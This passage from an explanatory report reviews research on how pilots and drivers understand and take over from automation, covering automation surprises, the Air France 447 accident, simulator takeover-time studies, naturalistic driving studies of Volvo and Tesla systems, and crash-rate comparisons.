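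The Dutch figure is based on what volunteer pilots remembered. It leaves out misunderstandings that pilots never discovered, and pilots who died in accidents could not take part. But the main finding, that surprises are common and seldom harmful, is plausible. Landman (2017), in work on how pilots respond to surprise, interprets the survey and an earlier study the same way.

### Too much trust or too little understanding?

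In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker (2017) used the same survey to test two explanations for automation surprises. The first, from Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, is complacency, or too much trust in the automation. The second, from Amy Rankin and her colleagues, is a "sensemaking" model in which people interpret what they see through their current understanding of the situation, and are surprised when the mismatch between the two becomes too large to ignore. De Boer and Dekker derived three contrasting predictions from these models.

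| Question | If complacency is the cause | If sensemaking is the better account | What pilots answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the surprise reduce your trust? | Yes, considerably | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change, and 9% a large reduction |
| Who or what discovered it? | Often an alert or a colleague | The pilot | 89% the pilot, 7% an alert, 5% a colleague |
| What caused it? | Too much trust, or poor situation awareness | Lack of knowledge about the automation | 63% named a system malfunction among the causes |

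De Boer and Dekker conclude that the sensemaking model fits better on all three points, but the question about discovery favours that conclusion, which weakens the test. The survey asked pilots to recall a time when they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and people who say that have usually noticed the problem themselves.

The answers about causes are even more doubtful. Most pilots blamed a malfunction, which neither model predicts. De Boer and Dekker count these answers as evidence that the pilots misunderstood the system, because certified aircraft systems rarely fail. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody checked the individual events. De Boer and Dekker also report that only 12 per cent of the answers blamed too much trust, but that is a share of the 315 causes pilots named. Pilots blamed it in 21 per cent of the 180 events. The figure for lack of knowledge is 19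 per cent. If that is a share of events, like the figure for malfunctions, pilots blamed too much trust and lack of knowledge about equally. Dekker was also not a neutral judge of the two models, because he had been arguing since 2004 that "complacency" explains nothing.

A study that tested pilots' knowledge directly gives better evidence that they misunderstand the automation. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe described five events in which working automation had surprised a crew and asked 202 airline pilots to explain them. Each questionnaire covered three of the events, and 178 of the questionnaires were usable.

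| What the aircraft did | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
|---|---|
| Overshot the radio beam leading to the runway after a sharp turn | 83% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot selected a new, lower altitude | 49% |
| Did not turn when the pilot selected a heading just after takeoff | 48% |
| Did not join the new approach after a change of runway | 29% |
| Missed altitude limits during a computer-controlled descent | 21% |

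The pilots did best on the event that would also happen in manual flight, in which the aircraft overshoots the beam because it meets it too fast and at too sharp an angle. In the two middle cases, the pilot has to remember an autopilot rule that has no equivalent in manual flying. The last two depend on calculations inside the flight computer that the pilot cannot see.

Neither flying experience nor experience with automation predicted which pilots would give good explanations. This is compatible with the Dutch finding that less experienced pilots have more surprises, because people can learn to avoid a surprise without learning what causes it. The pilots Sarter and Woods studied relied on a few familiar modes and switched to simpler ones when things became complicated. That works well until a situation forces them to use a mode they do not understand. Mauro and colleagues therefore recommend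 teaching pilots what each mode controls, what data it uses, what its target is and what it does next, as well as procedures.

The written test was limited because pilots had no displays to look at and may have known less about a system that their own aircraft did not have. A pilot who could not explain an event on paper might still be able to recover from it.

### Air France 447

In the cases so far, the automation kept flying the aircraft. Pilots have a harder task when it disconnects and they must fly by hand while working out what has gone wrong. This happened on 1 June 2009 to Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. All 228 people on board died. The BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents, published its final report in 2012.

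The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes, and the autopilot disconnected because it no longer had consistent speed readings. The standard response was to hold a known nose angle and engine power until the readings returned. According to the flight recorders, the co-pilots did not do this.

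| Time (UTC) | Time since disconnection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | 0 | The autopilot disconnects. One co-pilot takes over and raises the nose. A stall warning sounds briefly. |
| 02:10:16 | 11 s | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds. |
| 02:10:51 | 46 s | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds. |
| 02:11:42 | 1 min 37 s | The captain returns. Within seconds the warning stops, although the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
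| 02:14:28 | 4 min 23 s | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the sea. |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilots have to lower the nose to recover. The co-pilot who was flying mostly kept the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. According to the BEA, the speed reading was wrong for only 29 seconds on the left-hand display and about a minute on the right. The aircraft was already stalling by the time both were working again.

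The feedback was also misleading. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so it was silent when the stall was at its worst. If the pilot then lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning returned, which could make the right action seem wrong. The BEA added that the flight director, which displays suggested control movements, kept disappearing and reappearing and may have encouraged the pilot to raise the nose.

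The crew noticed the disconnection at once and the loss of speed readings within seconds, but they failed to diagnose the problem. The BEA concluded that they probably never understood that they had lost only their speed readings, and that they never identified the stall. Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude or the procedure for unreliable speed readings at that height. They had more than four minutes in total, but their actions in the first minute turned a temporary instrument fault into an emergency.

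The BEA also thought startle had played a major part. Landman distinguishes *surprise*, a mismatch between new information and what a person expects, from *startle*, a physical reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. Either can occur without the other. *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* proposes a model of how both can impair pilots. A clearer display may help with surprise but do little for a pilot too startled to take it in. Investigators cannot distinguish the two using the recordings from flight 447.

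The BEA examined thirteen earlier cases in which Airbus A330s or A340s had temporarily lost reliable speed readings while cruising, and the crews had kept control in all of them. But thirteen safe outcomes are too few to show that this handover to the crew was reliable, since they are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as one in five.

### What pilots have that drivers lack

Professional pilots can misunderstand automation even after years of using it, but training is one of several protections that reduce the harm. The pilots whom Sarter and Woods observed took classroom and simulator courses before flying the 737-300, and had to pass a four-hour simulator check. By contrast, a driver can use a partially automated car the day they buy it, with no instruction beyond the owner's manual. Some airlines also train pilots to manage startle and surprise. *Airline Pilots' Perceived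 Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise* reports interviews with ten pilots who had learned one such method. They found it useful but often left out some steps. These interviews cannot show whether the method improves how pilots fly.

Airline pilots also work in pairs, with one flying and the other monitoring, and air traffic controllers provide a further check. In the Dutch survey, a colleague was the first to notice only 5 per cent of surprises. This figure probably understates the value of a second pilot, because the survey did not count errors that a colleague caught before they caused a surprise. A second person does not guarantee a correct diagnosis, as flight 447 shows. Still, most drivers have nobody whose job is to help them watch the automation.

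The biggest difference between pilots and drivers is probably that pilots have altitude and much more time to notice a misunderstanding from the vehicle's behaviour and correct it. An aircraft that turns 70 degrees too far in open sky may do no harm if a controller notices, but a car that leaves its lane can hit something within a second or two. Even at Strasbourg, where the ground was close, the crew had about 45 seconds from the start of the descent.

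Drivers have some advantages over pilots. Their automation has far fewer modes, and they can see most hazards directly through the windscreen. They can also often brake or steer away without working out what the automation has done, whereas a pilot cannot stop in mid-air to think. The pilot studies therefore do not establish that drivers will do worse in every respect, but these advantages depend on the driver looking at the road.

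## What simulator and test-track experiments show about taking over a car

### How little slack a car has

The crew of Air France 447 had more than four minutes between the disconnection of the autopilot and the impact. A driver on a motorway may have only a few seconds, and the brakes need some of them. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed *v*, and its brakes slow it at a constant rate *a*. It needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At its original speed it would cover that distance in

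*v*²/(2*a*) ÷ *v* = *v*/(2*a*),

so braking must begin at least *v*/(2*a*) seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. The table assumes hard braking on a dry road, at 7 m/s².

| Speed | Stopping distance | Latest moment to start braking | What remains of a 7-second time budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 14 m | 1.0 s before the obstacle | 6.0 s |
| 70 km/h | 27 m | 1.4 s | 5.6 s |
| 120 km/h | 79 m | 2.4 s | 4.6 s |
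| 130 km/h | 93 m | 2.6 s | 4.4 s |

The Ford in San Antonio was travelling at almost exactly 120 km/h. At that speed, a driver with a time budget of seven seconds has 4.6 seconds to look up, understand the situation and move a foot to the brake. With a budget of five seconds, the driver has 2.6. On a wet road where the car can slow at only 4 m/s², braking takes up 4.2 of the five seconds.

A short delay in braking can lead to a high-speed collision because a car covers most of its stopping distance while it is still going fast. At 120 km/h, a driver who brakes one second too late hits the obstacle at about 78 km/h. Steering can take less time. Moving a car two metres sideways with a lateral acceleration of 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed, but the driver has to know that the next lane is free and then straighten the car without losing control.

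In Perrow's terms, a car is tightly coupled in the last few seconds before an obstacle, as the one in San Antonio was, but traffic as a whole is loosely coupled. Drivers can usually delay a journey or take another road, and a breakdown normally causes only a queue. The gaps between vehicles also provide slack, although drivers can use it up by following too closely. Driving by hand is fairly linear, since a stopped car ahead is an obvious hazard with an obvious consequence. Automation makes driving more complex by adding rules that the driver cannot see, such as the Ford's rule about stationary vehicles.

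### The standard experiment

Most experimenters have studied takeovers in much the same way, nearly always in a driving simulator. Participants learn how to switch the automation on and off. They then let the car drive itself, often while they read, watch a film or play a game. At some point the car issues a takeover request, usually a tone with a symbol on the dashboard. The reason may be a crashed vehicle in the lane, missing lane markings or a fault. The experimenters record what the driver does next, using four kinds of measure:

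- **Eyes on road:** the time until the driver first looks at the road.
- **Hands on wheel:** the time until the driver first touches the steering wheel.
- **Takeover time:** the time until the driver first deliberately steers, brakes or presses a button to take control.
- **Takeover quality:** how well the driver controls the car afterwards, judged for example by how hard they brake or swerve and whether they check the mirrors.

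Takeover time ends when the manoeuvre begins, so the braking time in the table has to be added to it. None of the four measures directly records when the driver understands the situation, and a driver with both hands on the wheel may still not know what is in the next lane.

### Five seconds or seven

In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) asked how early a car must alert an inattentive driver to take over. In a company simulator, 32 BMW employees travelled along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. The experimenters told them that the automation was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it signalled them to take over. Participants worked for 30 seconds at a time on a visually demanding task, using either a tablet or a screen in the centre console.

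After about 14 minutes, the takeover request sounded just as the vehicle ahead swung out and revealed an accident in the participant's lane. Half the participants were then five seconds from the crashed vehicles and half were seven. They could stop or move into the free middle lane. Another 17 employees drove the same route by hand and came upon the accident without a warning sound. After excluding some participants, Gold and colleagues analysed data from 28 people who had used the automation and 13 who had driven by hand.

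Among drivers who braked, those given five seconds to take over did so an average of 2.06 seconds after the request, and those given seven seconds did so after 3.10 seconds. The first deliberate steering movement came at 2.27 and 3.65 seconds, respectively. Drivers with the extra two seconds therefore used part of that time to respond later and part to manoeuvre for longer.

Drivers with the shorter budget responded faster but generally less well. They braked more and checked their mirrors less. Three of the fifteen were so overwhelmed that they stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority in either group checked their blind spot over their shoulder before changing lanes, so a vehicle there could have led to a second crash.

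The strongest acceleration after the request is a useful measure of takeover quality, because a car becomes unstable as its tyres approach the limit of their grip. It averaged 0.69 *g* when drivers had five seconds to take over and 0.58 *g* when they had seven, a difference that was not statistically significant. People driving by hand reached only 0.29 *g* and 0.18 *g* respectively. Drivers returning from automation with seven seconds had more time left for the manoeuvre than manual drivers with five seconds in total, yet they manoeuvred more violently. Gold and colleagues conclude that two additional seconds cannot fully make up for having been out of the loop.

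The automated group had been looking at a screen and the manual group had not, so some of the difference between them may come from distraction, which also harms people who drive by hand. The experiment is still a fair test of Level 3 automation, but it is less informative about an attentive Level 2 driver.

### When nobody is in a hurry

Many takeovers are not emergencies. A Level 3 car approaching its planned motorway exit can prompt the driver to take over well in advance. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied these non-urgent requests because most earlier work had covered urgent ones.

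The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) summarises an experiment in which 26 people aged 20 to 52 drove in a simulator at 70 mph, with and without a side task. The car prompted them to take over at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so. At 70 mph, a car travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and about 800 metres in 25.7. Responses were slower and more variable during the side task.

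The slowest response, 25.7 seconds, shows that designers cannot assume drivers will respond promptly to a request that does not seem urgent. The driver may not have needed that long, since nothing was about to happen and drivers could finish what they were doing and settle into their seats. Eriksson and Stanton criticise designing takeovers around the mean or median driver, and argue that cars should accommodate the whole range.

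### What lengthens a takeover

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments done by late 2018, with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

In the first of three analyses, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment. This gives the best evidence of cause and effect because the other conditions stay the same. Using a handheld device added 1.33 seconds to the takeover time on average, and a longer time budget added 1.35. A visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. In the few experiments that asked people to close their eyes before the request, this added 1.19 seconds. People responded one second faster the second time they had to take over.

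Next, they looked for correlations across all the experiments. Such correlations draw on more data but can mislead. For example, drivers seemed to respond faster when the situation required a more complex decision, probably because experimenters tended to combine complex decisions with urgent hazards, which make people respond faster.

Finally, they fitted a statistical model to estimate the effect of each condition with the others held constant. The model predicts the logarithm of takeover time, so each condition multiplies the time by a factor. In the baseline for the following table, a Level 3 car gives an audible takeover request in an urgent situation. The driver is doing a visual task that leaves the hands free and does not have to consider other road users. Each other row changes one condition.

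| Situation | Estimated mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s |
| The driver is holding a device | 2.71 s |
| The driver has to take other road users into account | 2.58 s |
| The request makes no sound | 2.66 s |
| The request includes vibration as well as sound | 1.80 s |
| The driver has no visual task | 1.95 s |
| The situation is moderately urgent | 2.75 s |
| The situation is not urgent | 3.43 s |
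| The car is at Level 2 | 1.62 s |

Because the factors multiply, a driver who is holding a phone and has to watch for other traffic would need about 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 = 3.25 seconds on average to take over. With a five-second time budget, that leaves about 1.75 seconds, which is too little to stop from 120 km/h.

The analysis found no clear effect of age, even though some of the experiments compared people in their twenties with people of about 70. Zhang and colleagues suggest that takeover times largely reflect how soon people choose to act. Older drivers may react more slowly but take over promptly out of caution.

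The difference between how fast people can respond and how fast they choose to also explains the effect of the time budget. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, quoted by Zhang and colleagues, gives mean takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. Drivers used roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the time available. An engineer therefore cannot treat the mean takeover time from one experiment as the time that people need. The mean would fall with a shorter budget, but drivers might respond faster only by not checking their mirrors.

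### The slowest drivers

A car must give nearly every driver enough time to take over, so the slowest responses matter more than the mean. In both of the groups tested by Gold and colleagues, the average driver braked early enough to stop. But response times vary, and they usually have a long tail of slow values. If the braking times followed a log-normal distribution, a common model for such data, about 6 per cent of drivers given five seconds and 2 per cent of those given seven would have braked too late to stop at 7 m/s². These percentages are rough because the groups had only 15 and 13 people. A driver who brakes too late may also still be able to steer away.

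Even a very low failure rate matters when many people use a system. If 100,000 cars each issued one urgent request a day and one driver in a thousand responded too late, 100 responses would be late every day. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, experimenters would need about 3,000 takeovers under the same conditions with no failures. The 129 experiments had about 4,500 participants in total, but they were spread over hundreds of different conditions.

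Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer mean takeover times also had a wider spread (correlation 0.82). The mean therefore gives some information about the slowest responses, but not about the rare driver who has fallen asleep. Most published averages also leave out people who never responded, since they have no takeover time. Earlier reviews had suggested that distracted drivers need at least seven seconds, or that ten seconds seems adequate. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe time budget based on their data.

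A fast response can also indicate a poor takeover. Someone who wrenches the wheel after one second has a better takeover time than someone who spends two seconds checking the next lane. Simulator studies have also found that people can drive worse for a while after taking over from automation. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022), in *Automation Aftereffects*, use that term for degraded manual driving, delayed responses and more aggressive avoidance manoeuvres. A successful takeover therefore also depends on how well the person responds and drives afterwards, which the meta-analysis did not measure.

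### When the car gives no warning

Without a takeover request, the driver has to notice the problem and realise that the car will not deal with it. Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested this on a Swedish test track with 106 Volvo employees.

Participants sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that drove itself almost perfectly for 30 minutes behind another car, at up to 70 km/h. The experimenters had told them to supervise it throughout. The car in front then swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag.

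The study had three stages:

1. Thirty people received only general instructions and no reminders to watch the road. The test car braked for the obstacle by itself. Only six people steered away, and one was asleep. More than a third had at some point looked away from the road, or closed their eyes, for over eight seconds.
2. Sixteen people read a manual that explained the car's limitations and their duty to supervise, and the car reminded them to look at the road when their attention wandered. This time it did not brake for the obstacle, a rubbish bag. Five people hit it.
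3. Sixty people had half an hour of classroom training, with videos of situations in which the car would need their help. They also received attention reminders, and half of them had to keep their hands on the wheel. Sixteen hit the obstacle.

In the last two stages together, 21 of the 76 people crashed, or 28 per cent. The reminders made drivers watch the road much more, but all five people who hit the bag in the second stage had their eyes on the road for the last five seconds. Requiring drivers to keep both hands on the wheel did not help either. Nine of the 30 people with the requirement crashed, compared with seven of the 30 without it in the same stage, a difference well within chance.

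When asked why they had not acted, people who crashed often said they had trusted the car. One said, "At first I thought, no it might handle this". On average, those who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. Most of those who crashed in the third stage said they had realised too late that they had to intervene.

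Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed videos of the same 76 people. The obstacle came into view about 11 seconds before the test car would reach it, disappeared behind the leading car, and reappeared when it was about three seconds, or 60 metres, away. At 70 km/h, braking takes up 1.4 of those three seconds. A driver who had missed the earlier glimpse therefore had about 1.6 seconds to respond, and waiting one second to see whether the car would brake used up most of that. Those who crashed were later than the others at every step, from their first sign of surprise to steering and braking, and some never put their hands on the wheel.

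Pipkorn and colleagues distinguish a declared limitation, which the manual or training mentions, from a silent failure, in which a system does not work as intended. The automation here had reached a declared limitation. The driver faces the same task in both cases because no warning comes, but drivers can learn about a declared limitation beforehand, and these drivers had learned about this one in training. Even so, some of them seem to have trusted half an hour of smooth driving more than the training.

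Earlier in the second stage, after 15 minutes, the car had drifted into the neighbouring lane, and six of the 16 people did nothing. In the laboratory, people tend to miss the first failure more often than later ones, but here five of the 16 still crashed 15 minutes after the drift. One reason may be that the car eventually steered back by itself if the driver did not, which could have taught people to expect it to recover.

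The phrase "eyes on threat" in the study's title describes many of the drivers who crashed, but not all of them. Among the 16 who crashed in the third stage, 38 per cent had looked away from the road at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7 per cent of those who avoided the obstacle, so inattention still mattered. But most of those who crashed were looking ahead throughout those five seconds, so a rule that only requires drivers to watch the road cannot prevent all such crashes.

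The evidence that trust was the cause is weaker, because people rated their trust after the event. Someone who has just hit an obstacle may say they trusted the car because that would explain why they did nothing. Some participants also said they were in a controlled test, where hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. No group drove by hand, so nobody can say how many of these people would have hit the obstacle in an ordinary car.

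*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, reports that drivers using the automation began their first relevant manoeuvre later and came closer in time to a collision than those driving by hand. Most people driving by hand acted before a hazard had fully developed. The study found one isolated difference in when drivers first looked at a pedestrian, which may have been due to chance. Like the test-track results, these findings point to a delay between seeing a hazard and acting on it.

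Level 3 cars can also fail without a proper warning. TU Dresden (2022) describes a study with the vehicle inspection company DEKRA of how people respond to malfunctions in such a car. Participants were only partly able to take over quickly and safely. According to DEKRA, the study dealt with requests to take the wheel while the car was displaying inaccurate information. A Level 3 driver may have been watching a film and depends on the display most at that moment, so an inaccurate one can delay diagnosis of the problem.

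### How well the results apply to real roads

Only five of the 129 experiments in the meta-analysis used a real car. Drivers in a simulator know that they are safe, and Zhang and colleagues think this could make them take over less urgently than they would on a road. Simulator quality made no significant difference to takeover times, but comparing simulators with each other cannot show how well they match a road. The direction of an effect, such as the delay from holding a phone, probably carries over to real driving better than its size in seconds.

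Other features of the experiments probably make drivers look faster than they would be in daily life. People in a takeover experiment expect to take over, and they have often practised. In 92 of the 129 experiments, each person went through more than one condition, and a single earlier takeover can shorten the next by a second. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, a 2025 simulator study from Delft, still uses this approach. Each participant did a memory task and took over nine times, with a time budget of seven seconds. Every request came between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation had started. This design is efficient for comparing traffic densities and side tasks, which was its purpose, but it cannot reproduce the surprise of someone who has let the car drive for an hour on a familiar road.

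Participants also have little time to become complacent. Even the 30 minutes on the Volvo track are short compared with months of commuting, in which a driver might see the automation succeed thousands of times. Over those months, drivers could learn the automation's limitations or stop believing it has any. A single session cannot show which happens. The BMW and Volvo employees in these experiments also may not be typical of the people who buy such cars.

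Some researchers have studied takeover requests in real traffic. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues took eight professional driving assessors into traffic jams in a car that simulated Level 3. In this "Wizard of Oz" vehicle, a person secretly drove while the participant believed the automation was driving. The assessors described their thoughts aloud while supervising the system and responding to its requests. Such a study can show what a skilled driver looks for during a takeover, in traffic that no simulator fully reproduces. But eight experts are too few, and too unlike ordinary drivers, to correct the estimates for ordinary drivers.

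The slowest drivers are a practical problem now that Level 3 cars are on sale to the public. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot gives the driver ten seconds to respond to a takeover request, according to Good Morning America. That is more than most experiments allowed, and well above the average takeover time in almost all of them, but Eriksson and Stanton's slowest driver took more than twice as long. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a *minimal risk manoeuvre* by itself, braking to a standstill with its hazard lights on, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. This reduces the danger from a slow or sleeping driver, though a car stopped on a motorway is also an obstacle for the traffic behind it. It also depends on the car detecting that the driver needs to take over, which the test car in the Volvo experiments did not do.

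## What observation on public roads shows about drivers and partial automation

Researchers run *naturalistic driving studies* to find out how drivers' habits change over a longer period than a takeover experiment allows. They put cameras and other recorders in cars and let people drive wherever they normally would for weeks or months. Two of the most detailed studies come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by car insurers, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Both lent cars to volunteers, so they show how people adapt to a new car over a month, but not what owners do after a year.

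### A month with a borrowed Volvo

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) studied 29 drivers in the Boston area who each had a Volvo S90 for four weeks between 2016 and 2019. The car's Pilot Assist system steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep their hands on the wheel. Analysts watched video of motorway driving and noted when drivers used a phone or the car's controls, ate, groomed themselves or handled objects. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers separately analysed those who drove before both updates (group A), between them (group B) and after them (group C). The table gives the percentage of driving time that each group spent on these distractions.

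| Group | Weeks 1–2, no automation | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, no automation | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

The IIHS news release *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) says in summary that all three groups did distracting things more often with Pilot Assist than without it. It omits the first two weeks, when groups A and B did them less often with the system on. They seem to have been careful at first and relaxed later, as the research on complacency would predict. With Pilot Assist on, group A also had both hands off the wheel 0.5 per cent of the time in the first half of the month and 6.2 per cent in the second. Group B almost never took both hands off.

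The evidence for this change is limited, however, because groups A and B hardly used the system. In the last two weeks, the ten drivers in group B used Pilot Assist on motorways for a total of about 36 minutes, so their 24.7 per cent represents about nine minutes of eating, grooming and similar activities. Group A used it for about an hour in the same period, and the difference between its driving with and without Pilot Assist could have been due to chance.

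Group C provides more data, with about 26 hours of Pilot Assist, but it differed from the other groups in several ways. The researchers had recruited these drivers for their heavy motorway use and emphasised the system's benefits when training them. It is unclear whether the training, the software or the drivers explain why the group was so distracted from the start.

Drivers also chose when to switch the system on. Someone who wants to eat a sandwich may turn on Pilot Assist first, in which case the system has not caused the distraction. The study therefore shows that distraction and automation often go together, but not how much less distracted the same people would have been in a car without Pilot Assist.

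The video coding is another possible source of error. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reported an early analysis of ten of the Volvo drivers. IIHS later found mistakes in the coding and redid all of it. The corrected figures still showed more disengagement after a month.

### Learning the timing of the reminders

Most partially automated cars issue reminders when the driver seems inattentive. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) examined how 14 people responded to these reminders during a month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3. None had used partial automation before. Cameras recorded the driver's face, the seat area, the central display and the road ahead.

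The car's Autopilot system inferred attention from small turning forces on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, it responded in stages:

1. A blue light flashed on the central display, with a message asking the driver to turn the wheel slightly. There was no sound.
2. The light flashed faster and a short tone sounded, followed by two tones if the driver still did nothing.
3. A continuous tone sounded, the car slowed down, and Autopilot became unavailable for the rest of the trip.

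The volunteers drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 alerts, about one every three miles. In 98 per cent of cases they responded during the silent first stage. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of these brief alerts rose by 26 per cent, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of alerts that continued past the first stage fell by 64 per cent, from 4.2 to 1.5.

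Drivers had learned how long they could keep their hands off the wheel before the car alerted them. In the periods around the brief alerts, the share of time with both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. Glances away from the road and display rose by 9 points, as did activities unrelated to driving. Drivers were no faster to put a hand back on the wheel, taking nearly three seconds on average, but they took their hands off again about a second sooner after the alert stopped.

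The reminders prevented some long lapses, which are more dangerous than short ones. But the silent first stage could last about 15 seconds, twice the seven seconds that many simulator studies allow for a takeover. A hazard could therefore appear, and the car could hit it, before an inattentive driver heard anything.

Turning force is also a poor measure of attention. In about half of the brief alerts, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough. Drivers sometimes stopped an alert by nudging the wheel with a knee. The alerts drew drivers' eyes away from traffic and to the display. Drivers looked at the road 77 per cent of the time just before a brief alert but only 56 per cent during it.

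The final stage, which locked drivers out of Autopilot, occurred 16 times. One driver accounted for 12 of these lockouts, and only one lockout happened in the fourth week. This suggests that losing access to Autopilot deters even persistent misuse, but the evidence comes mostly from one driver.

Mueller and colleagues analysed only the alerts and the ten seconds before and after them, so they cannot say how attentive drivers were over the whole trip. For about a third of the brief alerts, they had no usable record of where the driver was looking, for instance because of darkness or sunglasses. They also did not compare Autopilot with manual driving. Still, their results are good evidence that people learn what a monitoring system measures and do just enough to satisfy it.

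### Older studies that found attentive drivers

A larger study for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, was more reassuring. The *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* covered 120 drivers who each borrowed one of ten cars for four weeks. They drove 216,585 miles, about a third of them with both steering and speed control automated. The drivers did things unrelated to driving, but the study found that these "were not related to feature use", meaning use of the automation.

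*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, from MIT, also concluded that drivers stayed alert enough to cope, which its researchers called "functional vigilance". They examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and identified 8,729 difficult situations among them. But a hazard that the driver never noticed, and that came to nothing, might not have led to a disengagement, so the sample may overrepresent occasions when drivers were paying attention.

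A later MIT study, *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, used 290 disengagements that drivers initiated in non-critical situations. According to InsideEVs, drivers looked away from the road more with Autopilot on. Both MIT findings could be true, since people can look away more often and still catch most problems. But crashes are so rare that drivers could handle thousands of difficult situations well and still crash more often than they would driving manually.

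### Do cars with partial automation crash less?

To learn whether these changes in behaviour affect safety, researchers have to compare crash rates. Partial automation usually comes in the same car as automatic emergency braking, which prevents some crashes by itself. A fair comparison therefore needs three versions of the same model: one with neither feature, one with emergency braking alone, and one with both.

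Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, made such a comparison for the 2017–2019 Nissan Rogue, using police-reported crashes in 17 US states. After adjusting for the driver's age and sex, the state and the model year, she calculated each group's rate as a ratio of the rate for cars with neither feature. For crashes into the vehicle ahead on motorways, the ratio was 0.51 with emergency braking alone and 0.38 with emergency braking and Nissan's partial automation, ProPILOT Assist. Dividing the second by the first isolates the difference that goes with partial automation:

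0.38 / 0.51 ≈ 0.74.

Cars with both features thus had about 26 per cent fewer of these crashes per mile than cars with emergency braking alone. Cicchino then repeated the comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where few drivers would be using ProPILOT Assist. If the system was preventing the crashes, the difference should have largely disappeared there.

| Car and crash type | Road | Rate with partial automation ÷ rate with crash avoidance alone | 95% confidence interval |
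|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end | Motorway | 0.74 | 0.55–1.00 |
| Nissan, rear-end | 35 mph or less | 0.57 | 0.41–0.80 |
| Nissan, leaving the lane | Motorway | 0.75 | 0.56–1.00 |
| Nissan, leaving the lane | 35 mph or less | 0.69 | 0.51–0.93 |
| BMW, leaving the lane | Motorway | 0.89 | 0.68–1.17 |

The Nissans' apparent advantage was at least as large on slow roads, so something other than the automation probably explains much of it. Better headlights could be part of the reason. According to IIHS (2024), Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have them, and on motorways the difference in lane-departure crashes was greatest in the dark. People who pay extra for such a system may also drive differently.

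Another reason for doubt is that drivers use these systems so little. Cicchino cites a field test in which drivers used Volvo's Pilot Assist for an average of only 8 to 20 per cent of their motorway miles, depending on the software version. If Nissan owners used their system for 20 per cent of their motorway miles, and crashes were spread evenly over those miles, a system that prevented every relevant crash while it was on would lower the rate by only 20 per cent, less than the difference she found.

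But low use also makes a real benefit hard to detect. At the same level of use, a system that prevented 30 per cent of crashes while it was on would reduce the overall crash rate by only 6 per cent. The study included only 69 motorway lane-departure crashes among Rogues with ProPILOT Assist, far too few to detect a reduction that small or to rule out a similar increase.

The check on slow roads is also limited, because Cicchino had only total mileage for each group of cars, not mileage by road type. If buyers of ProPILOT Assist did more of their driving on motorways, they would have fewer slow-road crashes per total mile even if they drove no more safely on slow roads. They would also have more motorway crashes per total mile, which could hide a real benefit. The check therefore casts serious doubt on the apparent benefit but does not disprove it.

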